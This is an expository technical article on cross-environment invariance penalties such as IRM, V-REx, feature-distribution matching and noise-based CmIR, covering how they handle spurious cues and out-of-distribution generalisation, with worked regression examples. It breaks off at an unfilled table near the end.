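# Cross-environment invariance penalties against spurious cues, and how well they carry over to new distributions

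## Spurious cues, training environments and what invariance means

An invariance penalty is an extra term in the loss that a machine-learning model minimises in training. It grows when the model's internal summary of an input, or the rule that turns this summary into a prediction, changes from one set of training conditions to another. Researchers use such penalties to stop a model from relying on patterns that happen to hold in its training data but may fail elsewhere. The idea came from statistical work on cause and effect, and since about 2019 researchers have applied it to neural networks for images, text and video. Its record is mixed. Lopez-Paz (2026), who helped to invent the best-known method, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* that there is only limited evidence that it beats ordinary training.

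In one video clip from CMU-MOSI, a speaker makes a negative comment while smiling. CMU-MOSI is a standard collection of more than 2,000 online clips, each with a sentiment score from −3 (most negative) to 3 (most positive). In *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, Mai and Han (2026) gave the clip to a model that takes in words, voice and face, and the model got the sentiment wrong. They attribute the error to the model having learned to rely on smiles at the expense of what speakers say. This is a single clip, chosen to demonstrate their own method, which gets it right, so it cannot establish how often smiles mislead such models, or even that the smile caused this error. But the mechanism is general, and the smile is a useful example for defining the terms.

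### Environments, cues and test sets

An environment is a set of conditions under which people collect or generate data, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, which share a task but differ in vocabulary, style and local biases. Some differences are fairly harmless, as when two video collections differ in lighting but a smile signals praise equally often in both. But if a smile signals praise nine times in ten in one collection and six times in ten in the other, a model that relies on smiles to predict praise will make more mistakes in the second.

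A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the label in training but whose link to the label can change in new conditions. A content feature is one whose link to the label stays the same in every environment considered. On Mai and Han's account, the smile is a spurious cue and the meaning of the words is a content feature. Both definitions depend on which environments are considered. Among speakers who smile only when pleased, the smile is a content feature. If the environments also include sarcastic speakers, even the words "great job" are no longer a content feature.

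In a neural network, an encoder turns each input into a vector, called the representation, and a predictor turns the representation into a label. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the pooled data from all environments. That average does not distinguish content features from spurious cues, so ERM uses whatever lowers it. Lopez-Paz illustrates this with a well-known case in which most training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. The network learns to classify green pictures as cows, memorises the few photographs that break the pattern, and reaches zero training error. It then misclassifies new pictures of cows on beaches.

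An in-distribution test set does not reveal this because it comes from the training distribution, where green still goes with cows. The reliance on green shows up as error only on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, which comes from a different distribution. The common practice of shuffling data can even hide the problem. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that the original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular benchmark derived from it, shuffled the data so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers. This discards the record of what stays stable from writer to writer. Similarly, if 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture and 90% of those from another do, the difference is evidence that the background is a spurious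 cue, but pooling the pictures removes that evidence.

The formal aim is to find a prediction rule f that does well in its worst environment. If R_e(f) is the expected loss of f in environment e, then f should minimise the largest R_e(f) over all environments, including those nobody has sampled. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) poses the same problem and stresses that the available data come from far fewer environments than the rule must work in. The problem therefore requires an assumption about how the unseen environments relate to the seen ones, and the assumption usually proposed is a causal one.

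### Invariant causal prediction

*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with first formalising the link between causation and invariance. A model that predicts a target from its direct causes keeps working when someone intervenes on other variables in the system. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reasoned in the other direction that if causes have a stable relation to the target, a search for stable relations may find the causes.

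Peters and colleagues assume, in the linear case, that in every environment the target Y equals a weighted sum of the inputs in some set S*, plus noise. The weights and the noise distribution are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the inputs in S*. The inputs may follow any distribution. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y satisfy this condition whenever the environments arise from interventions on variables other than Y. Interventions on Y are excluded because they change the relation that must stay the same. An incomplete set of causes may fail the condition, and so may a set of indirect causes.

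The procedure, invariant causal prediction, tests, for every subset of the inputs, whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same spread of residuals in all environments. It reports only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. For example, if {A, B} and {A, C} are the subsets that pass, it reports A. The set of true causes passes with a probability that the user chooses, say 95%, and whenever it passes, every reported input is a true cause.

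This guarantee makes the method conservative. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so even the empty set passes the invariance test and the method identifies no causes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes it could in principle identify.

Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast. The data gave the activity of 6,170 genes in two environments: 160 unmodified samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked a single gene. To predict the effects of a given gene, they left the strain lacking that gene out of the training data, then used it to check the predictions. A prediction counted as correct if the deletion pushed the target gene's activity into the outermost 1% of its normal range, at either end. Of the eight cause-and-effect pairs that could be checked, six were correct. Random guesses would succeed 9.2% of the time, and none of the rival methods got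 more than two of its top eight right. Eight pairs is very few for so much data, and the hit rate depends on the settings. With a looser requirement on how well the model must fit, the method produced 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. Both hit rates are still far above chance.

Environments can also come from splitting a single dataset. In a second application, Peters and colleagues split records of 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college, and looked for stable predictors of who earned a degree. They could split on distance because it precedes the degree and so cannot be an effect of it. Splitting on an effect of the label can break the stable relation that the method is looking for.

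Two problems keep the procedure from being used on video and text. First, the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even for the yeast data, Peters and colleagues first selected ten candidate causes per gene and then considered at most three at a time. Second, the inputs must be variables that could plausibly be causes, and the pixels in an image do not cause the object it shows. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a stable representation of the inputs instead of a stable subset. Mai and Han state the condition for each modality, or kind of input, such as text, sound or video: given the representation, the label must have the same distribution in every environment.

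Causal language applies more loosely here. A speaker's words and smile are arguably both effects of what the speaker feels, not causes of it. The words count as a content feature because their link to the label is stable across environments, regardless of the direction of causation.

### A regression with two inputs

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with a small example, which Lopez-Paz takes up again in 2026. There are two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y:

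- X₁ is random with mean zero and variance s.
- Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance s.
- X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1.

So X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the number s differs between environments. Like the smile, X₂ is an effect of the target and is often very informative about it.

Least-squares regression of Y on both inputs gives X₁ the weight 1/(s+1) and X₂ the weight s/(s+1). Each input is in effect a noisy reading of Y, with noise variance s for X₁ and 1 for X₂. The best combination weights each reading inversely to its noise variance, so the weights change with s. Regression on X₂ alone gives the weight s/(s+½), which also changes with s. Among regressions that use any input, only the one on X₁ alone has a constant weight, which is 1.

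Arjovsky and colleagues use two training environments, with s = 10 and s = 20. The best weight on X₂ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. ERM on an equal pool of the two gives X₂ a weight of 0.94, with a mean squared error just under 1 in both environments. The invariant rule, which predicts Y by X₁ alone, has errors of 10 and 20. Mixing the environments in other proportions does not help, since every mixture puts the weight on X₂ somewhere between 0.91 and 0.95. Finding the invariant rule is therefore hard for a training method, which has to discard an input that cuts the error more than tenfold because its best weight shifts from 0.91 to 0.95.

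The example also shows that "invariant" can mean several things. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) distinguishes invariance of the label's whole conditional distribution, invariance of its conditional mean, and invariance of the risk, which is the expected loss. Here they come apart:

- Given X₁, the mean of Y is X₁ in every environment, so the conditional mean is invariant. This is the version that IRM adopts.
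- The spread of Y around that mean is s, which varies, so the conditional distribution is not invariant. Invariant causal prediction, which demands equally spread residuals, would with enough data reject every subset of inputs here and name no cause. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same complaint about it.
- The risk of the invariant rule is also s, so it varies as well. Only one linear rule has the same risk at every value of s, and it is the rule that predicts Y by X₂ alone, with an error of 1 throughout.

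In this example, requiring equal risk across the training environments selects the spurious cue and discards the cause. This result depends on the noise in Y varying between environments, which it may not do in other problems. But it shows that the different forms of invariance are not always interchangeable.

### What invariance costs and what it buys

In an environment with s = 4, fitting the regression on both inputs gives weights of 0.2 on X₁ and 0.8 on X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.8. Using the invariant rule instead in the same environment raises the error to 4, five times as much.

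The benefit of the invariant rule appears when X₂ becomes noisier. Let v be the variance of the noise in X₂, which has been 1 so far. The error of the fitted rule is 0.04s + 0.64v. If v rises to 100 while s stays at 4, that error is about 64. The invariant rule does not use X₂, so its error remains 4. The table adds a compromise rule with weights 0.6 and 0.4, which is the least-squares rule for s = 4 and v = 6.

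| Test environment | Fitted rule (0.2, 0.8) | Compromise (0.6, 0.4) | Invariant rule (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 4, v = 1 (as in training) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4 |
| s = 20, v = 1 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 20 |
| s = 0.5, v = 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| s = 4, v = 6 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| s = 4, v = 100 | 64 | 17 | 4 |

A change of environment is not enough to justify the invariant rule. In the row with s = 20, the environment has changed a good deal, yet the fitted rule, which relies on the spurious cue, is better by a factor of almost fourteen. When only s changes, the invariant rule is better only if s falls below about 0.67, and then by no more than 0.64. Its large gains all come from changes to v, which alter the mechanism that produces the cue. With s at 4, the invariant rule is better only if v exceeds 6.

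Dropping the smile as a cue helps if the new speakers smile for different reasons, such as politeness or sarcasm. If they smile for the same reasons but mumble, the smile becomes more useful than before because their words are harder to make out.

Arjovsky and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion in favour of the invariant rule, because they allow environments to differ in almost any way. Their set of environments includes every change to the equations for X₁ and X₂, and changes to the noise in Y within a finite range. One of their examples fixes X₂ at a million. Since X₂ can take any value, a rule that puts any weight on it can have an arbitrarily large error, and only the invariant rule has a finite worst-case error. The result is correct, but it depends on the assumption that the cue can change without limit.

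Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) object to this in *Anchor regression*. They agree that the causal rule is optimal against arbitrarily strong interventions on the inputs, and that ordinary least squares can fail arbitrarily badly under such interventions. But they argue that interventions are seldom that strong in practice, and that the causal rule can do much worse than least squares on data that resemble the training set or differ from it only moderately. Grunenwald and colleagues found a similar loss in neural models of text, where IRM lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points.

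Anchor regression makes only part of that sacrifice. It adds a penalty to least squares for the part of the prediction error that a recorded variable, such as the time or place of collection, can explain. A number γ sets the strength of the penalty. At γ = 1 the method is ordinary least squares, and at larger values it minimises the worst-case error over shifts up to a size set by γ. The compromise rule in the table is similar. It is never the best at the extremes, but it beats both other rules at v = 6.

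The penalty weight λ in neural-network training controls the same kind of trade-off. At λ = 0, training minimizes only the ordinary prediction loss, while large values increase invariance but reduce predictive accuracy. The right setting depends on how much the spurious cue's mechanism can change after training, but we can observe only how much it varies across the training environments.

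## What the penalty compares: losses, feature distributions or paired representations

Invariance penalties commonly compare one of three things between environments. IRM and related methods compare how well one prediction rule suits each environment. Domain adaptation methods, developed to transfer a model from one dataset to another, compare the distributions of representations. Paired penalties compare the representations of two versions of the same input. The choice determines which cues the penalty can remove and what useful information it may remove with them.

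### One prediction rule for every environment

Let Φ be the encoder, w the predictor and R_e the expected loss in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues state IRM as a constrained problem:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise R_e(w∘Φ) in each training environment taken alone.

The problem has two levels because each constraint is itself a minimisation. Checking an encoder would mean training a separate predictor to completion in every environment, and this would have to be repeated at every training step because the encoder changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty.

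The obvious penalty is the distance between w and the best predictor for each environment, but gradient descent cannot use it to reach the right representation. In the earlier regression, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the noise variance s differs between environments. Suppose the representation leaves X₁ unchanged and multiplies X₂ by c, so that c = 0 is the right answer. At s = 10 the best weight on X₂ is 0.91, so the best weight on the scaled X₂ is 0.91/c, which is 91 at c = 0.01 and 909 at c = 0.001. The distance therefore grows without bound as c approaches 0, then drops to zero at c = 0.

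The slope of the loss with respect to w works better. It is zero exactly when w is optimal (for a convex loss), and it changes smoothly with c. One loophole remains. Multiply the representation by 0.001 and the predictor by 1,000, and every prediction stays the same while the slope shrinks a thousandfold. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing the predictor. They prove that for linear models a single fixed multiplier of 1 is enough, with the encoder producing the prediction itself. This gives IRMv1:

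minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The dummy multiplier w is held fixed. The slope of the loss with respect to w in environment e shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce that loss. In the regression, ERM gives weights of 0.06 for X₁ and 0.94 for X₂. The slope is then +0.59 at s = 10, where the predictions are slightly too large, and −0.59 at s = 20, where they are slightly too small. These slopes cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM stops at those weights. The penalty squares each slope, so they no longer cancel, and each environment contributes 0.34.

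Only two linear rules make the penalty zero in this example. One predicts Y from X₁ alone, and the other always predicts zero. Rescaling the zero rule doesn't change its predictions, so it can't reduce the loss in either environment, and the penalty cannot exclude the rule. The ordinary loss does exclude it, because the zero rule has a total loss of 60 over the two environments and the X₁ rule has 30.

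IRMv1 needs labelled data from at least two environments, a record of which environment each example came from, and a cue whose strength differs between environments. An implementation that squares a noisy slope overestimates the true square, so Arjovsky and colleagues compute the slope on two separate batches and multiply the results.

### Equal losses: V-REx

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, drop the slope and compare the losses themselves. Their penalty, V-REx, is the variance of the losses across environments:

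minimise Σ_e R_e + λ · Var(R_1, …, R_m).

Coloured MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits, shows how V-REx works. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape errs 25% of the time in every environment. The digits are also red or green, and a rule based on colour errs 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other. If these error rates are used as the losses, the colour rule has a total loss of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, while the shape rule has a total of 0.50 and no variance. The shape rule therefore scores better under V-REx once λ exceeds 80. It is worse than the colour rule in both training environments but better in the test environment, where the colour rule errs 90% of the time.

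As λ grows without limit, V-REx selects the rule with the lowest loss among those whose losses are equal across environments. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that this requires such a rule to exist with a finite loss and the average loss to be bounded below. The result does not guarantee that the selected rule uses content features, which happens only if those features predict the label equally well in every environment.

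When they do not, V-REx can choose the wrong input, as requiring equal risk did in the earlier regression. Krueger and colleagues add that the outcome reverses if only the noise in X₂ varies between environments, because the rule must then rely on X₁ to keep the losses equal. In one of their simulations with varying noise in Y, the squared error in the weights on the non-causal inputs was 19.2 for V-REx, against 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting each environment's label variance from its loss reduced the error to 1.0, still ten times IRM's, but worsened results in the cases V-REx had handled well.

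IRMv1 has a different weakness when environments also differ in how common each kind of input is. Krueger and colleagues made versions of Coloured MNIST in which the training environments contained different mixes of classes, digits or shades. In strongly unbalanced versions, they tried 340 random settings of the training parameters, and IRM never beat chance. Risk extrapolation beat chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials, depending on what was unbalanced. This is a real advantage, but most settings failed for both methods. On recommender systems, *RMBRec* (2026) likewise reports that the variance penalty enforces equal losses more stably than IRMv1's slope penalty.

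V-REx needs the same data as IRMv1. IRM is the better choice when some environments are noisier than others, while V-REx is better when they differ only in their mix of inputs.

### Equal feature distributions

An older family of penalties pushes the representation toward the same distribution in every environment, regardless of the labels. Three versions are common.

CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the covariance matrices of the representation in two environments. If these matrices are C₁ and C₂, the penalty is ‖C₁ − C₂‖², the sum of squared differences between their entries, usually divided by a constant. Some versions also compare the means.

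Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function k. Draw z and z′ from one environment and u and u′ from the other. The penalty is

E k(z, z′) + E k(u, u′) − 2 E k(z, u),

which is large when representations resemble others from their own environment more than those from the other one. If k is the ordinary dot product, this is the squared distance between the two means. With a Gaussian k it is zero only if the whole distributions match.

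Domain-adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to predict from the representation which environment an input came from. The discriminator minimises its loss L_D, while the encoder and predictor minimise Σ_e R_e − λ·L_D. At the ideal solution, the discriminator does no better than chance.

None of these penalties uses labels, so one of the environments can consist entirely of unlabelled data, which IRMv1 and V-REx cannot use. This is a practical advantage, but leaving out the labels also causes the penalties' main defect. If the share of each class differs between environments, the distribution of a good representation should differ too, and the penalty discourages that difference.

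Suppose that half the clips in environment A and nine in ten in environment B are praise, and that there is no spurious cue. A model trained normally on A alone would classify both environments perfectly. If the representation is forced to have the same distribution in both, the predictor must label the same share of clips as praise in A and in B, because it receives only the representation. The table gives the best accuracy possible under this constraint.

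| Share labelled praise in both | Best accuracy in A | Best accuracy in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 100% | 80% |

In the first row, 90 of every 100 clips in B are praise, but the model may label only 50 as praise, so at least 40 must be wrong. Changing the share labeled as praise only shifts errors from one environment to the other. The example and its proportions come from Arjovsky and colleagues, who put the ceiling in the second environment at 20% and call it worse than guessing. That figure seems to be a mistake, because a classifier that is perfect in A can reach 60% in B, and even the worst assignment of labels would give 40%. The harm is smaller than they state, but the penalty still takes 40 points off accuracy in B on a problem that needed no penalty.

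One remedy is to match feature distributions separately within each class, which requires labels in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this could in principle solve Coloured MNIST, where the class shares and the mix of digit shapes are the same across environments. It fails if, say, sevens make up more of the high digits in one environment than in the other, because the distribution of shapes within the class then differs even though shape is still good evidence of the class.

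In the regression, the variance of any linear combination of X₁ and X₂ rises with s unless both weights are zero. A covariance penalty at full strength therefore sets both weights to zero, which removes the cause along with the cue.

### Equal representations of paired inputs

The paired penalty compares individual inputs. Let x be a clip and x̃ the same clip with the smile edited out and the words left alone. Over all such pairs, the penalty is the average of

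‖Φ(x) − Φ(x̃)‖².

A penalty that compares paired representations needs pairs, which are hard to obtain because the same event rarely occurs twice with only the cue changed. Most pairs therefore come from editing examples or adding noise to them. The penalty itself needs no labels, although the edit must leave the correct label unchanged. Different class proportions do no harm, because a representation that encodes only praise gives both members of a pair, x and x̃, the same vector however common praise is.

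However, the encoder can again lower the penalty by rescaling. If it shrinks every representation vector by a factor of 1,000, the penalty falls by a factor of a million, and a linear predictor can multiply its weights by 1,000 to produce the same outputs. Fixing the length of the vectors prevents this. Without this or a similar constraint, a falling penalty is poor evidence that the model has stopped using the cue.

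Even with the scale fixed, the quality of the pairs limits how well the penalty works. If the edit blanks the whole face, the penalty pushes frowns and tears out of the representation along with polite smiles, including the expressions that reveal what the speaker feels. If both versions of every clip have the same background music, the penalty does nothing to discourage the model from using the music.

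### Which demand is strictest

If Φ(x) = Φ(x̃), any predictor that takes Φ as input gives the same output for x and x̃. But equal outputs don't imply equal representations. Suppose Φ(x) = (2, 1), Φ(x̃) = (1, 2), and the predictor adds the two numbers. Both outputs are 3, but the representations differ and can still be used to tell which version of the clip the model received. A penalty on paired representations is therefore stricter than one on paired outputs.

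The difference matters if someone later trains a new predictor on the same encoder. A predictor that subtracts the two numbers gives 1 for the original and −1 for the edited clip, which makes it a smile detector. Requiring equal representations prevents this for every future predictor, while requiring equal outputs constrains only the current one. If nobody will replace the predictor, the stricter penalty may discard information for no benefit.

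By the same reasoning, the paired penalty is stricter than the other two families, provided that one environment consists of edited copies of the other with the same labels. If both members of every pair have the same representation, then the joint distribution of representation and label is the same in both environments. The feature distributions therefore match, and the same predictor is optimal in both environments, with equal losses. A paired penalty of zero thus makes all the others zero except IRMv1's, which also requires the shared predictor to be at its optimum. Real environments contain different people saying different things, so there are no pairs and the ordering does not apply.

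The other families have no such order among themselves:

- In the praise example, a representation that simply encodes the true class supports one perfect rule everywhere but has different distributions in A and B.
- If half the clips are praise in both environments, and smiles always mean praise in one and complaint in the other, a representation that encodes only smiles has identical distributions, but the best rule reverses.
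- Equal losses and a shared best rule can also come apart, as they did in the regression.

So a model that relies entirely on a spurious cue can pass a CORAL or MMD check, and one that uses no spurious cues can fail it.

### How large the penalty weight should be

A small λ leaves the cue in place, and the λ needed to remove it can be surprisingly large. In the regression, IRMv1 lowers the weight on X₂ from ERM's 0.94 to 0.77 at λ = 10, 0.46 at λ = 100, 0.23 at λ = 1,000 and 0.06 at λ = 100,000. Near the right answer the penalty becomes extremely flat, so using the cue a little barely raises the penalty and still improves the loss. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001, which is the same as setting λ to 100,000.

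Some penalties do not fade in this way. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) uses the physics of phase transitions to predict how a model's use of a cue changes with λ. In its model, which multiplies an encoder weight by a predictor weight, the benefit of using a cue grows with the square of the encoder weight when both weights are small. If the penalty also grows with the square, it can outweigh the benefit, and the model stops using the cue at a finite λ. If the penalty grows with the fourth power, it is always smaller than the benefit close to zero, so the model still uses the cue somewhat at any finite λ.

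MMD on the means and CORAL on both means and covariances are of the squared kind, while V-REx and CORAL on covariances alone are of the fourth-power kind. IRMv1 starts like the fourth-power kind, but its higher-order terms can make the path irregular, so raising λ may temporarily increase the use of the cue. Domain-adversarial training gives unstable paths that vary between random starts.

For the squared kind, Wang, He and Cui derive the value of λ at which a feature disappears:

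λ_c = (a²/μ − μ)/γ,

where a measures how well the feature predicts the label, μ is the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) and γ measures how much the feature's behaviour varies between environments. Take μ = 0.1, a cue with a = 0.8 and γ = 1, and a content feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. The cue disappears at λ = 6.3 and the content feature at λ = 24. Between those values the model keeps only the content feature, even though the cue is the better predictor. But the content feature pays too. By their formula it has already lost about two fifths of its weight at λ = 6.3.

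When λ exceeds the upper limit, training removes the content feature as well. This happens sooner with little data, because chance differences between small samples make stable features look unstable. Wang, He and Cui saw earlier damage in their simulations with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192. The broad pattern held in small neural networks, though the critical values of λ changed. These are controlled settings with known features, and a few training environments are not enough to determine γ with certainty. The theory explains why a usable range of λ may exist but does not give that range for a new dataset.

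Penalty weights differ enormously between tasks. Krueger and colleagues searched between 100 and 1,000,000 on Coloured MNIST, but used 0.1 on a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Grunenwald and colleagues found that especially careful calibration is needed when a cue has some legitimate meaning, as actors' names do in film descriptions.

### When to apply it

The timing of the penalty matters as much as its weight. Krueger and colleagues got their best results on Coloured MNIST by training with a low penalty weight for about 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and then raising it in a single step.

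If the penalty is strong from the start, the network has not yet learned useful features, and the easiest way to satisfy the penalty is to give the same output for every input. Training then has trouble moving away from this constant output. If the penalty comes too late, the network has already memorised its training examples. Its losses are close to zero in every environment, so they hardly differ, and their slopes are close to zero too. Both V-REx and IRMv1 then have almost no effect. Krueger and colleagues confirmed that ordinary training alone, continued long enough, drives both penalties down on Coloured MNIST. A low penalty in an overfitted network is therefore weak evidence of whether it uses colour.

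They suggest raising the weight when the gap between training and validation accuracy begins to widen. On Coloured MNIST, the start of memorisation is easy to see because colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average and shape 75%, so training accuracy above 85% must come from memorising. The suggestion has the considerable advantage of using only data from the training environments. But they derived it from the same runs they use to illustrate it, and they say it needs testing on another task.

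### Attempts to set the weight automatically

Because results depend heavily on λ, several groups have tried to avoid choosing it by hand. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) slightly changed the V-REx penalty and proposed a theory-based scheme for tuning λ.

A later line of work starts from total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its whole domain. Image restoration uses it to remove noise while keeping sharp edges. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, show that, under some conditions, IRMv1's squared slope is a total-variation penalty on the loss, seen as a function of the predictor w. They propose replacing the squared slope with the absolute slope, averaged over w and then squared:

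minimise E_w[R] + λ · (E_w|slope of R with respect to w|)².

Their analysis also implies that a fixed λ is not enough in general and that the weight should depend on the representation. They left designing such a weight to future work.

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, learn the penalty weight λ during training. They treat λ as a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for turning a constraint into a term of the objective, and compute it with a second network that takes the encoder's parameters as input, about 11 million of them for the largest encoder. The encoder minimises the total objective, while the second network adjusts λ to maximise the penalty term. On simulated data, learning λ while keeping IRM's squared penalty raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 85.6% to 88.3%.

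The method only partly automates the choice of λ. The penalty term is never negative, so the second network can always increase it by raising λ, and the objective sets no upper limit on λ. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the parameters are bounded, which Wang, Lai and Zhong justify by the largest number a computer can store. Their convergence theorem gives the k-th training step a length of 1/k^p, with p greater than 1. Steps that short add up to a finite distance, so the parameters must converge, but the theorem does not establish that they converge to the intended balance between loss and penalty. In practice, then, the final λ depends on the learning rates and on when training stops, which the user still has to choose. The user also has to choose when the penalty starts. On the simulated data, the two networks begin training against each other only at epoch 2,001, after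 a conventional warm-up.

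## Simulating environments by adding noise to the features

IRM and V-REx need environment labels, and the paired penalty needs two versions of each input. Most video datasets have neither. Mai and Han designed CmIR (causal modality-invariant representation) for such data. It simulates environments by adding random noise of several strengths to the features, then penalises differences between the representations of the noisy copies. The method needs no environment labels or list of suspect cues, so it would be widely useful if it removed spurious cues. But adding noise equally in all directions mostly makes a model less sensitive to all features, including content features.

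### How CmIR works

CmIR begins after other networks have turned the words, voice and face in a clip into one feature vector each. On CMU-MOSI each vector has 150 numbers. The noise goes into these vectors, not into the original sound or picture. For each modality, training then takes these steps:

1. Make K noisy copies of the feature vector X. Copy number e is X + eα·ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every feature and α sets the basic strength. The copies therefore get steadily noisier.
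2. Pass X and its copies through an encoder that outputs two vectors for each: an "invariant" part and a "spurious" part.
3. Measure the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between the invariant parts of every pair. With K copies and the original there are K(K+1)/2 pairs. The total is the invariance penalty, R_inv.
4. Pass the invariant part of the clean vector to the predictor, which combines it with those of the other modalities. The predictor never receives the spurious parts.

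On CMU-MOSEI, a similar but larger collection with over 22,000 clips, Mai and Han use five noise strengths from 1 to 5, which gives 15 pairs of environments. On CMU-MOSI, they use a single noisy copy with strength 0.1, which gives only one pair of nearly identical environments.

This is a paired penalty in which the second copy is made by adding noise instead of by editing. The idea is older than CmIR. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) penalised the distance between a network's outputs for an image and for a copy with Gaussian noise added to its pixels. It computed the ordinary loss only on clean images, because training directly on noisy ones made the network underfit. CmIR likewise computes its prediction loss on clean features. Mai and Han tried comparing the outputs of a separate predictor for each modality, but settled on comparing representations.

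Two more terms are meant to keep the invariant and spurious parts distinct. The orthogonality term, R_dec, normalises the vectors in a batch of clips, computes the dot product of each clip's invariant part with every clip's spurious part, and penalises the size of the resulting matrix. Mai and Han give less weight to products between different clips for three of their six datasets. They use the term as a less computationally demanding substitute for minimising mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

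Orthogonality is a loose substitute, and Mai and Han acknowledge that it is only an approximation. Suppose each clip with sentiment y has the invariant part (y, −y, 0, 0) and the spurious part (0, 0, y, −y). Every dot product between the two parts is zero, so the orthogonality term is fully satisfied, yet each part reveals the sentiment.

The reconstruction term, R_rec, prevents the encoder from simply throwing information away. A decoder tries to rebuild X from the two parts together, and the term is its squared error. The full loss adds these terms over the modalities m:

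minimise L_pred + Σ_m [ λ₁R_inv + λ₂R_dec + λ₃R_rec ].

L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss. Only R_inv involves the simulated environments. The other terms sort information into two parts but do not determine which part a smile belongs in. Whether CmIR removes the smile from the prediction therefore depends on R_inv.

### Why the noise penalty shrinks weights

Take the simplest possible encoder, which outputs a weighted sum of the features, z = w·x, and let the predictor use z unchanged. Give it two copies of the same clip with noise strengths α₁ and α₂. The clip's own features are identical in both copies, so they cancel:

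z₁ − z₂ = w·(α₁ε₁ − α₂ε₂).

This difference is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation √(α₁² + α₂²)·‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Its expected absolute value is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. The expected penalty, summed over all pairs, is therefore a constant times ‖w‖. If both copies reuse one draw of noise at different strengths, |α₁ − α₂| replaces the square root, which changes only the constant.

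That expression contains neither the features nor the labels, so a model that puts all its weight on smiles gets the same penalty as one that puts the same amount of weight on words. If CmIR squared the distances, the penalty would be a constant times ‖w‖², which is the ridge (L2) penalty that statisticians have long used to keep weights small.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived a more general version for networks that train on noisy inputs. With squared-error loss and small noise of variance η², the noise has the same effect as adding to the ordinary loss

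η² · ½ · (the average squared slope of the outputs with respect to the inputs).

His expansion also yields a term in the second derivatives, but it vanishes at the minimum to the same order of accuracy. The remaining term is a Tikhonov penalty, the general name for a penalty on how steep or rough a function is. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, so the penalty is ridge again. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that for linear regression, adding noise is exactly equivalent to this penalty at any noise level.

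Two later papers extend the result. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) finds that noise acts as a weighted ridge penalty in random-feature models, which are networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) treats noise in neural networks as a Tikhonov penalty on first derivatives.

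CmIR does not meet these assumptions. Its encoder is non-linear and noise with a strength of 5 is not small, so slopes at the clean input only roughly approximate the penalty. Its predictor is also not fixed, so the encoder can lower the penalty by rescaling, as with other paired penalties, while the model keeps using the same features. The linear result therefore shows the penalty's basic tendency but does not fully describe what CmIR learns.

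### What shrinkage does to a cue

A small example shows why shrinkage is a poor way to remove a spurious cue. Let the label Y have mean 0 and variance 1. The content feature X₁ is Y plus noise of variance 1, and the cue X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 0.25, so in training the cue is the better predictor. The model predicts aX₁ + bX₂ and minimises

E(Y − aX₁ − bX₂)² + r(a² + b²),

where r is the strength of the squared noise penalty. At the minimum, a(1 + r) and b(0.25 + r) both equal 1 − a − b. The ratio of the cue's weight to the content feature's weight is therefore

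b/a = (1 + r)/(0.25 + r).

The ratio is 4 at r = 0 and falls towards 1 as r grows, but never goes below 1. The table gives the mean squared error when the cue behaves as in training, when it is unrelated to the label but has the same variance, and when it follows −Y instead of Y.

| Rule | Content weight | Cue weight | Ratio | Error as in training | Error, cue unrelated | Error, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
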